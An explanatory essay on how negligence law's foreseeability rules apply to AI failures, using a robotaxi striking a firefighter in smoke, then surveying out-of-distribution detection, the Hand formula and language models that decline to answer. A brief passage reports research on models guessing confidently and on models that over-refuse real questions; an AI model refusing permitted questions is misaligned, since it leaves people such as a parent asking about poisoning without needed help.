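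There is a good case for making the company pay. It earns the fares, it chose the precautions, and it expected about four serious injuries a year, so it can set money aside for them. The man with the mirror could not have planned for his injury in the same way. If taxpayers covered the cost, the company would also have less reason to reduce the number of injuries.

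## Describing the harm: how general a risk negligence law asks about

Whether Jeff, the cruel manager, could have foreseen his layoffs depended on how one described them. The same is true of accidents, and courts have to settle on a description to decide who pays. Under negligence law's general-type-of-harm rule, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, but not its exact form or how it came about. A court still has to choose how to describe the type, and that choice often decides the case.

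### Duty, breach and proximate cause

An injured person who sues for negligence in the US has to prove five things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected (proximate cause), and that there was an injury. Courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*.

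Judges decide whether there was a duty, and if they find none, the case ends before a jury hears it. They have long disagreed about whether foreseeability should be part of that decision. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case, a railroad guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to others generally and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

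States still differ on how foreseeability bears on duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding on duty. Oregon's courts in effect presume it, and those in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. A 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi found that most state courts considered the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently considered a general range of harm. Abungu reports that little has changed since, although Kentucky's courts have moved away from the detailed approach because judges were using it to dismiss too many cases.

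Juries usually decide whether the defendant breached the duty. They consider how likely and how severe an injury would have looked to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, and what precautions were available. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, uses the word "foreseeable" twice in its definition of negligence (Zipursky 2009). The exact injury does not matter at this stage. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

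Under proximate cause, juries decide whether the injury that happened was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable ...", in the words of a Connecticut court. A plaintiff can lose because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. But two cases that Abungu cites show that courts can be generous to plaintiffs. In one, a collision derailed a train engine and sent it around a circular track into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Both courts held that the harm was foreseeable.

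Other people's misconduct does not automatically excuse a defendant either. In a case about an injured rescuer, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's view that even a crime need not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected. A robotaxi company therefore can't escape liability merely because firefighters put out no cones, just as a driver's inattention did not prevent a jury verdict against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

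### The cases behind the rule

English courts once applied a harsher rule, from the 1921 case *Re Polemis*. Dockworkers carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited gasoline vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Because a falling board could be expected to do some damage, the court held the ship's charterers responsible for everything that followed directly, even though nobody could have anticipated the spark.

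That rule lasted until the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from Australia. Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound*, after a ship whose crew carelessly discharged furnace oil into Sydney harbor. According to Casebriefs, a website for law students, the oil spread to a wharf about 600 feet away, where workers dropped molten metal onto floating cotton waste. The burning waste lit the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

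The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways and interfered with work there, and under *Polemis* that minor damage could have made the operators liable for the fire too. The Privy Council held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It described the damage as damage by fire, which was unforeseeable, so the operators were not liable in negligence. If the judges had described it as "damage to the wharf", the operators would probably have lost.

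Two years later, an injured child benefited from the rule in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went exploring, and the younger one knocked a lamp into the hole. Some paraffin escaped, vaporized and exploded, sending flames 30 feet into the air. The boy fell in and was severely burned.

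The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a law journal note on the case, counsel for the Post Office conceded before the judges in London that minor burns might have been foreseeable, but argued that a 30-foot flame was different in kind. The judges instead described the risk as burning, and the boy won. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion was one way in which a paraffin lamp could burn a child. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". Lord Pearce added that it would be unfair to demand too much precision, since things can go wrong in countless ways.

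Nine months later, Lord Pearce also heard *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, and this time he found for the defendant. A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Somebody knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several bystanders, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Factories in Britain and the US had used such covers for more than 20 years. Only experiments after the accident showed that the material gives off water above 500 degrees, and that this water turns to steam and causes an eruption.

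Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. Everyone knew that an object falling into the bath could splash and burn people, so he argued that the eruption was just a bigger splash. The judges thought that unrealistic. They described the foreseeable risk as splashing, which would have reached only about a foot from the bath, and treated an eruption caused by a chemical change as a different risk. Doughty lost the £150 that the trial judge had awarded him.

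The trial judge had used an even broader description. He held that it was common knowledge that some substances would explode in such heat, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution to keep them out of the bath. Lord Justice Diplock objected that the factory's whole business was putting things into the bath. On the trial judge's reasoning, it would have been liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked that a material was safe, which would amount to strict liability.

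The House of Lords again chose a broad description in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000). The council had left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats for more than two years, although it knew about the boat and planned to remove it. The boat looked sound but was rotten. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and left him paraplegic. The Court of Appeal accepted that children might play on the boat and get hurt, but held that nobody could have foreseen them propping it up. The Lords took the risk to be that children would "meddle with the boat at the risk of some physical injury" (quoted in E-Law Resources' *Jolley v Sutton*). The boy won, but his damages were reduced by 25% because he was partly at fault.

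According to the summary of the case in the Law Gazette's *Tort*, the council admitted that it should have removed the boat because of the risk of minor injuries. Removing it would also have eliminated the risk of serious injuries at no extra cost. For Lord Hoffmann and Lord Hobhouse, whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable" depended on the cost of avoiding it as well as its probability. A reasonable person may disregard an unlikely danger that would be expensive to avoid, but should deal with an equally unlikely one if doing so costs nothing.

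In the US, section 29 of the Restatement limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (that is, wrongful in civil law). Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, explains that the drafters preferred the name "scope of liability" to "proximate cause" because the defendant's act is often not the closest cause in space or time. Law teachers often use the example of a man who hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The man isn't liable for the broken toe, because the risk that made his act careless was that the gun might go off.

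Courts can still disagree about why an act was careless. In the Iowa Court of Appeals' *Hill ex rel. Hill v. Damm* (2011), a 13-year-old girl got off a school bus at the wrong stop, met a man there, and was murdered by an accomplice he had hired. The trial judge thought murder was not among the risks that made the bus company careless, and ruled for the company before the jury could decide. Her parents appealed on that question. The judge's ruling makes sense if the only reason for letting children off at the right stop is to keep them from getting lost or run over, but not if another reason is to keep them away from people who might harm them.

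### Why a lamp is not a furnace cover

Only some of these decisions fit a test that treats two harms as the same type if the same precaution would have prevented both. The test works for *Hughes*, where a watchman would have prevented any burn, and for *Jolley*. It fails for *The Wagon Mound*, because not spilling the oil would have prevented both the fire and the mess on the slipways, and for *Doughty*, because keeping the cover out of the bath would have prevented both the splash and the eruption.

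I think a better explanation is what people knew about the source of the danger. Everybody knew that paraffin lamps burn children and that rotten boats are unsafe to play on, and only the way the accidents happened was surprising. In the oil and furnace-cover cases, the hazard itself was new to people. They had good reason to think that furnace oil on water would not burn, and 20 years of use suggested that the furnace covers were safe.

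Even this is only a guide, since Lord Steyn called in *Jolley* for "an intense focus on the circumstances of each case". Building Law Monthly's *Occupier Liable to Child for Injuries Sustained* takes the decision to mean that judges should not give too much weight to precedents with similar facts. Lawyers will still compare AI models with the lamps and furnace covers in earlier cases, because they have little else to rely on.

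AI failures on unfamiliar inputs usually resemble the lamp case more than the furnace cover case. Developers know that models can fail on such inputs, and published research documents these failures for many kinds of input. A model that misses a person in smoke is a known source of danger behaving in an unpredictable way. The furnace cover case is a better comparison when a failure contradicts careful tests and long experience.

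### One failure at four levels of detail

Suppose a robotaxi drives down a smoky street at 25 miles an hour and breaks the leg of a firefighter kneeling to connect a hose. The software gave the firefighter a score of 0.31 for "person", and the car brakes only for scores above 0.5. The company had never tested its cars in smoke, and the cars did not slow down in poor visibility. The lawyers could describe what went wrong in at least four ways.

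| Description | Could the company have foreseen it? | What could it have done? |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits someone | Certainly | Nothing in particular, short of keeping its cars off the road |
| The car misses a person partly hidden by smoke | Yes, with a little thought about fires | Test in smoke, slow down in poor visibility, avoid reported fires |
| The car misses a kneeling firefighter in smoke lit by red flashing lights, on a street with no cones | Only as one of thousands of combinations | Simulate that scene, if someone had happened to pick it |
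| This exact grid of pixels gets a score of 0.31 | No | Nothing |

If courts asked whether a developer could have foreseen the exact pixels that led a self-driving car to fail, nobody injured by the car could win, because no developer can predict them. Human drivers would also escape liability. A woman who hits a pedestrian in fog could not have foreseen the exact pattern of light that reached her eyes, but no sensible court would treat this as a defense.

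The company's lawyers would do better with the third description, because it sounds reasonable and the engineers can truthfully testify that none of them thought of that scene. The natural answer is *Hughes*. The kneeling, the red lights and the missing cones are details of how the accident happened, like the paraffin turning to vapor in that case, and the company can be liable without having foreseen them.

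The second description fits section 29 best. The company was arguably careless because it sent cars into smoke without testing them or slowing them down. The obvious risk was that a car would fail to detect someone and hit them, which is what happened.

"The car hits someone" also makes the injury foreseeable, but a description that broad does not separate careful companies from careless ones.

The legal rule is about types of harm rather than the kinds of failure engineers talk about. The firefighter has an ordinary traffic injury, however odd the software's error was, and a company that puts cars on the road will seldom persuade a court that such injuries were unforeseeable. Its better argument is that it did not breach its duty, because it had no reason to take the precaution he says it should have taken. That argument does depend on the kind of failure.

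Suppose instead that the company had tested its cars in many kinds of smoke and made them slow down in it, and they had done well. But the fire department was using a new foam that, unknown to anybody, absorbs the laser pulses the car uses to measure distance, and the software treated the gap in its readings as empty road. The firefighter could no longer complain that the company ignored smoke. He would have to argue that models sometimes fail on unfamiliar inputs, which is almost as general as "some substances explode". A court that followed *Doughty* would probably reject his claim unless he could point to a more general precaution, such as making the car stop whenever its readings have a large gap.

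### Whether AI errors strain the rule

Some legal scholars doubt that the old cases are adequate for machine learning. Yavar Bathaee, as Abungu summarizes him, argues that AI models find patterns in huge datasets that no human can visualize, and reach solutions that no human would think of. He reasons that if a model's builders can't foresee what it will do, it is hard to see how a "reasonable person" could. Weston Kowert and several others make similar arguments. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can predict all the ways an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safety measures would be enough.

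In a 2020 article, Andrew Selbst argued that people who use AI in their work can find its errors so hard to predict that negligence law can't easily deal with them. In later work, he and two co-authors complained that writers usually blame the "black box" for making accountability impossible. The two positions are compatible, since a doctor who uses a diagnostic model is much less able to predict its errors than the company that trained it.

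Bathaee's question is a good one about particular failures, but it has less force against a rule that does not require anyone to foresee them. Maarten Herbosch argues that a developer or user can be liable as long as the category of harm was foreseeable, and that negligence law needs adjustments rather than an overhaul. Gabriel Weil proposes that judges hold developers liable if the developers could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. His proposal concerns proximate cause, where courts following *Hughes* already do something similar. But neither Herbosch nor Weil says exactly how general the category should be, and judges could still describe the same accident differently.

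Abungu goes further and argues that developers partly cause this unpredictability themselves. Engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out of it. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about how water and beans become coffee and ignores where the water comes from. Similarly, developers who choose a very large neural network over a simple decision tree gain accuracy but lose much of their ability to explain or predict what the model does. Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices and thinks that people who made them should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. If developers reply that the whole industry builds models this way, Abungu answers that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

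This is a good answer to developers who treat unpredictability as something outside their control. It is less useful for showing that they were careless, because more transparent designs may perform worse. A car that recognized pedestrians by hand-written rules would be easier to understand but would very probably hit more of them. Choosing the opaque design could then be reasonable, although it would also give the company a stronger reason to test the car thoroughly.

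Abungu would change the rules on duty and leave breach and proximate cause as they are. In states where judges examine the facts closely when deciding duty, Abungu would have them treat one broad category of harm as foreseeable: any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous AI agent. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly postpones a critically ill heart patient's operation and the patient dies. Today the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have anticipated that scheduling error, but under the proposal a jury could hear the case. The change would matter less for robotaxis, because a company whose cars use public streets will rarely succeed in denying that it owes a duty to the people on them.

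*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, while the traditional categories of tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) rely on foreseeability. It calls this mismatch the "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on the reason for the AI's failure. Under this proposal, developers would have to track where the parts of their workflows came from.

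Such records would help. In the pneumonia study, a list showing which hospital supplied each X-ray, and how many of that hospital's patients were ill, would have pointed to the shortcut. But even with full records, investigators can't always find out why a model failed, and an injured person may not be able to pay for the attempt. Finding the cause also doesn't establish fault by itself. A developer is more clearly at fault for missing a shortcut that a simple check would have exposed than for missing one that experts took years to find, so a court has to consider what the developer could have foreseen.

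Rane would focus on the developer's diligence. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than people and does not belong where its decisions could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut this presumption by, for example, publishing a full analysis of how the model behaves or having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. The company that never tested its cars in smoke would rightly struggle to rebut it. However, a representative sample may contain hardly any smoke, so the developer would also need to have the testers try the model in rare and dangerous conditions.

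### The objection that everything is foreseeable

A critic could say that these broad categories make foreseeability meaningless. Every carmaker can foresee that its cars will hurt people, and every AI company can foresee that its models will malfunction. If that were enough, the foreseeability requirement would protect no defendant, and negligence would become strict liability.

The usual reply is that the plaintiff still has to prove breach. The careful company whose car injured the man with the mirror had expected injuries of exactly that type. He could easily establish duty and proximate cause but should still lose, because he can't name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Many US courts use the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and gravity of the harm, and they can learn almost nothing about any of these from the statement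 that "the car may hit someone."

I find this reply convincing only if the broad description isn't used to argue breach. After an accident, a plaintiff can always find some test that would have revealed the problem, and can say that a company that knew its models fail on unfamiliar inputs should have tested more. The trial judge in *Doughty* made much the same mistake when he reasoned from "some substances explode" to "every possible precaution". The plaintiff should have to name the precaution, and the court should weigh it without hindsight.

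Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, which need not be sufficient, so Benhamou and Ferland's point that nobody can know which precautions would be enough is weaker than it seems. Some precautions also work against dangers that nobody has listed. The Post Office could have left a watchman at the manhole without understanding paraffin vapor. A robotaxi that slows down when it can't see well is safer in smoke, fog, dust and other low-visibility conditions, including ones its engineers overlooked.

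When a general precaution is easy to take, even a remote danger can be reason enough to take it. In a separate case decided in 1966, the owners of ships damaged in the *Wagon Mound* fire presented different evidence about what the crew should have known. The judges held that a reasonable person would guard against even a very small chance of harm if the harm could be great enough, and that the *Wagon Mound*'s operators had no good reason to discharge the oil. The operators were therefore liable to the shipowners, although an earlier case had found them not liable in negligence for the same fire's damage to the wharf.

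The reply also has a practical weakness, because juries usually decide breach. A careful developer may have to litigate for years before it wins, whereas a ruling that it owed no duty could end the case early. Abungu thinks juries can handle these questions because they have long decided cases about complicated science, and that developers who took real care would still have a fair chance to prove it. That may be true, but the legal costs could be hard on a small company, and some developers would settle claims they should have won. But when a case is dismissed early, nobody examines the company's test records, which are often the only evidence of whether it was careful.

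A plaintiff who relies on a broad description of the harm must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. If the robotaxi would have broken the firefighter's leg even at 10 miles an hour, the company's failure to slow it down did not cause the injury. The firefighter would then need to show that a test in smoke would have led the company to fix the software or keep its cars away from fires.

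## Deciding whether a warning of uncertainty was a reasonable precaution

A plaintiff who has to name a precaution may say that the software should have flagged scenes it was likely to get wrong. Uncertainty estimation methods do this by estimating how likely each of a model's outputs is to be wrong. A related method, out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that look unlike the training data. A car has only a fraction of a second to check each image, while an investigator can spend weeks on one input after an accident. Whether the developer was careless to leave out such a warning depends on how many failures it would have caught, how many false alarms it would have raised, and how the car would have responded to it.

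### How a classifier becomes confident about nonsense

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities, usually with a formula called softmax:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all answers

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are 2 for "clear road", 1 for "smoke" and 0 for "person", the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If all three scores are ten times as large, "clear road" gets more than 99.99%. The probabilities of the three labels always add up to 100%, even if the picture shows something else, such as a bathtub.

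Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain about inputs that are extreme enough. ReLUs are simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network made of them divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores follow straight lines. The proof then takes three steps:

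1. Multiply almost any input by a larger and larger factor. It eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that region each score changes at a constant rate, and one score almost always outpaces the others.
3. The gap between the scores grows without limit, so softmax pushes the leading answer toward 100%.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the team's experiments showed a similar problem. A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs of the same kind, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. The team then trained a model to give low confidence on noise. Its average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible when there are ten answers to choose from, and to 26.3% on house numbers. It stayed at 76.4% on photographs of other animals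 and objects.

### Five ways to produce a warning

The simplest method flags an input when the model's highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probability. However, softmax measures uncertainty about which answer is right, so the highest probability can be low for a familiar photograph that shows both a dog and a ball, and high for an input unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues, who criticize out-of-distribution detection, tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Softmax and similar methods missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

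The energy score was one of those similar methods. It adds up the same exponentials as softmax but uses the logarithm of the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 12, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The logarithm is 2.4 in the first case and 12.4 in the second, and a larger logarithm counts as a sign that the input is familiar. The energy score takes as little computation as softmax, but it doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have low totals.

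Feature distance uses the numbers that the model computes shortly before its scores. The developer runs the training data through the model once and stores the average of these numbers for each answer, along with the spread around it. The detector then measures how far a new input is from the nearest average. This also takes little compute, but it fails if the model never learned features that set the new input apart. It can also depend on irrelevant details. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on images with unfamiliar marks or objects and found that detection varied with the color of these additions. Detection dropped most for methods based on features.

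An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same data from different starting weights. The developer averages their probabilities, so disagreement among the models lowers the confidence of the combined prediction. Five models need about five times as much storage as one, and about five times as much computation to train and run.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compares ensembles with other methods, including temperature scaling, on deliberately blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. It measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 20 percentage points. Temperature scaling divides all scores by a constant that the developer chooses using familiar data.

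| Method | Small photographs: median gap | Small photographs: worst quarter, at least | ImageNet: median gap | ImageNet: worst quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles did best in most of the tests, and five models were enough to get most of the benefit. But every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed familiar and unfamiliar species, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident. Ensembles also have a weakness that more data may not fix, since Li and colleagues argue that as the models train on more familiar data, they agree more on unfamiliar inputs too.

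Conformal prediction produces a list of answers instead of one. The developer takes, say, 999 labeled examples that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gave each right answer. The 950th highest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff. For a new input, the method lists every answer whose probability, according to the model, is at least the cutoff. The list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, however bad the model is. A bad model produces longer lists, and a long list can serve as a warning.

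This takes little computing, but it needs labeled examples, and the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as those examples, so it no longer holds under distribution shift. Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only on average across all inputs. If one scene in 10,000 is smoky, the list could be wrong in every smoky scene without breaking the guarantee.

### Why no detector works for everything

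*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that learns only from familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much data it has. An image of a lightly smoky street, for instance, might come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. The best way to classify it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, and the training data contain no information about that. Learning such a detector can be impossible even if the two sources never overlap, but it is possible under some conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style.

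In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) were more optimistic. They showed that detection is learnable if there is a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can then reject any input that is farther than that from every training example. They suggest that existing methods may do well on standard tests because the test data have properties like this that make detection easier. Real streets may not have such a clear separation, since thin haze turns into thick smoke gradually.

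These proofs are a good answer to a plaintiff who says the developer should have installed a detector for everything. They do not show that heavy smoke was undetectable, because an engineer who thinks of smoke can collect examples of it. A detector trained on those examples may not help with much else. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that category but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

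Recent tests show that how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the product. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best detector changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 image models, found that advanced training recipes made detection worse, so a developer who improves a model's training may weaken its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Results were especially poor in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), a study of models that analyze software. With thresholds that kept 95% of familiar inputs, detectors for classification tasks rejected between 5% and 15.6% of shifted inputs, compared with the 5% that random rejection would have achieved.

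### Fifty thousand false alarms

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the alarms from even a very good detector are false. The assessors that predict a model's errors have the same problem. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. That is far better than the average result in Li and colleagues' tests, but the detector would still raise about 50,000 false alarms and only 95 correct ones.

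- True alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 5% of 999,900 = 49,995

Only one alarm in 527 is true. Someone who hears that the detector "catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs" could easily assume that most alarms are true. The share of true alarms also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are (the base rate), which is not part of the detector's score. If 10% of the inputs were unfamiliar, as in the district near the wildfire, about two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be true.

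A car that checked one image per second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Engineers can require the alarm to last for several images, but this has limited benefit because an odd shadow that triggers the alarm in one image will probably still be there in the next.

### The Hand formula

The Hand formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, struck a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability that the barge would break loose (P) and the gravity of the resulting injury (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

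B < P × L

Most precautions prevent only part of the harm, so the right-hand side should be the harm that the precaution would have averted.

Suppose that each alarm costs $2, perhaps for a remote operator to glance at the image. The detector raises 50,090 alarms per million inputs, 95 of them for unfamiliar inputs, so the burden is about $100,000. If one uncaught unfamiliar input in ten causes $50,000 of harm, the detector averts 95 × 1/10 × $50,000 = $475,000, and leaving it out looks careless. If only one in a hundred causes that much harm, the detector averts $47,500, and a reasonable developer could do without it. The detector breaks even when about one in 47 causes that much harm.

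The result also depends on the quality of the detector. In the second row below, the developer sets the first detector's threshold to raise fewer alarms. The detector in the third row is about as good as Li and colleagues' average, and the one in the fourth is about as good as the best result for the code classifiers.

| Unfamiliar inputs caught | Familiar inputs flagged | Cost of alarms | Harm averted at one in ten | Harm averted at one in a hundred |
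|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | $100,000 | $475,000 | $47,500 |
| 70% | 1% | $20,000 | $350,000 | $35,000 |
| 40% | 5% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 15% | 5% | $100,000 | $75,000 | $7,500 |

A developer can't defend having no alarm by showing that the most sensitive one would have cost too much. At one in a hundred, the first detector fails the test, but the same detector with the stricter threshold passes. Each increase in sensitivity must also avert more than it costs. Going from the second row to the first costs another $80,000. It averts another $125,000 at one in ten, but only $12,500 at one in a hundred.

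The share of unfamiliar inputs that cause harm is the hardest number to find. A robotaxi company could estimate it by simulating unfamiliar scenes and counting how many end in a collision.

Dollar figures also give a false impression of precision, because nobody knows the exact price of a broken leg. Courts usually ask juries to consider the care a reasonable person would take, not to apply an equation. The formula is still useful because it makes both sides state what the precaution would have cost and achieved.

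### What happens after the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the system does. Nvidia's Alpamayo model carried clear information about obstacles in its lane but still planned paths into them. A separate alarm would be just as useless if the car's path-planning software did not use it.

A car that stops in response to a warning can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. On June 20, Zoox's car stopped in the middle of a fire scene and needed a remote operator's guidance to back out. Suppose a car stops at every alarm and one stop in 10,000 leads to a $50,000 collision. The 50,090 stops would cause about $250,000 of expected harm, raising the detector's total cost from $100,000 to $350,000. The detector would still be worthwhile if one in ten unfamiliar inputs caused harm, but not if one in twenty did.

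The response should therefore depend on the strength of the alarm. Slowing down slightly does little harm and gives the car more time to react, so a weak alarm can justify it. Stopping in traffic requires a stronger one. For an alarm of intermediate strength, the system can rely more on other sensors or ask a person to look. But that person will have to stay attentive through hundreds of false alarms for each true one, which few people can do for long.

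The robotaxi's software gave the firefighter it hit in the smoke a score of 0.31 for "person", but the car braked only for scores above 0.5. If the score was even roughly calibrated, there was almost a one in three chance that a person was in the road. The score may not have been calibrated in smoke, but the company could have made the car slow down without relying on the exact number. The firefighter's lawyer could argue that the car already had a warning and that the company set the threshold for acting on it too high. The company could reply that a lower threshold would have made its cars slow down for thousands of shadows and mailboxes. Its test records should show whether that is true.

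Some systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft's flight software, for example, has to hand over to a pilot or a simpler backup system. When no good response exists, it may be better to keep the system out of situations where it is likely to need one.

### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can usually stop safely by saying that it doesn't know, but it often guesses instead, partly because of how developers test models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests measuring only accuracy reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

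For some time, making models more capable did little to help them decline questions they should not have answered outright. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions, including how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the owner had not mentioned. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average. These models sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to decline the unsolvable ones.

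The best recent models decline much more reliably. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge updated in October 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to the questions it does not answer correctly. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The test also gives a net score, which right answers raise and wrong answers lower, while declining does not change it. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54. When the test was new, the top score was 13 and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The real improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

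A low rate of wrong answers does not by itself show that a precaution was reasonable, since a model that declined every question would give none. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that do not exist. The models that declined these questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. Those refusals can also do harm, for instance if someone needs to know whether a child has swallowed something poisonous.

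Whether a model declines to answer also depends on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, after controlling for confidence, whether a model's answer was right did not predict whether it would decline. A model that is confidently wrong will therefore usually answer. The problem can be severe in medicine. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested somewhat older models on clinical questions whose right answer was missing from the options, and the best model chose "insufficient information" only 38% of the time.

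### What other companies do

A developer whose system gave no warning of uncertainty may say that nobody else in the industry had such a warning. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. The leading US case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm. Radio receivers would have picked up the weather forecasts, but most tug owners did not supply receivers. Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

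A detector that does well on a published benchmark may fail on a company's own cars, whereas a radio that worked on one tug would work on another. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence that the detector would have worked on those cars. An industry custom of not using such detectors would support the developer if competitors had tried them and dropped them because of constant false alarms. If competitors had never tried them, the custom would show little more than that nobody had looked into them.

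Industry custom can also help the plaintiff. Once one company sells a language model that seldom guesses, its rivals will find it harder to argue that nobody could build one, though they may still argue that it declines too many questions that their own models need to answer. If a robotaxi company's competitors all slow their cars down when the software is unsure, the company would have to explain why its own cars don't slow down too.

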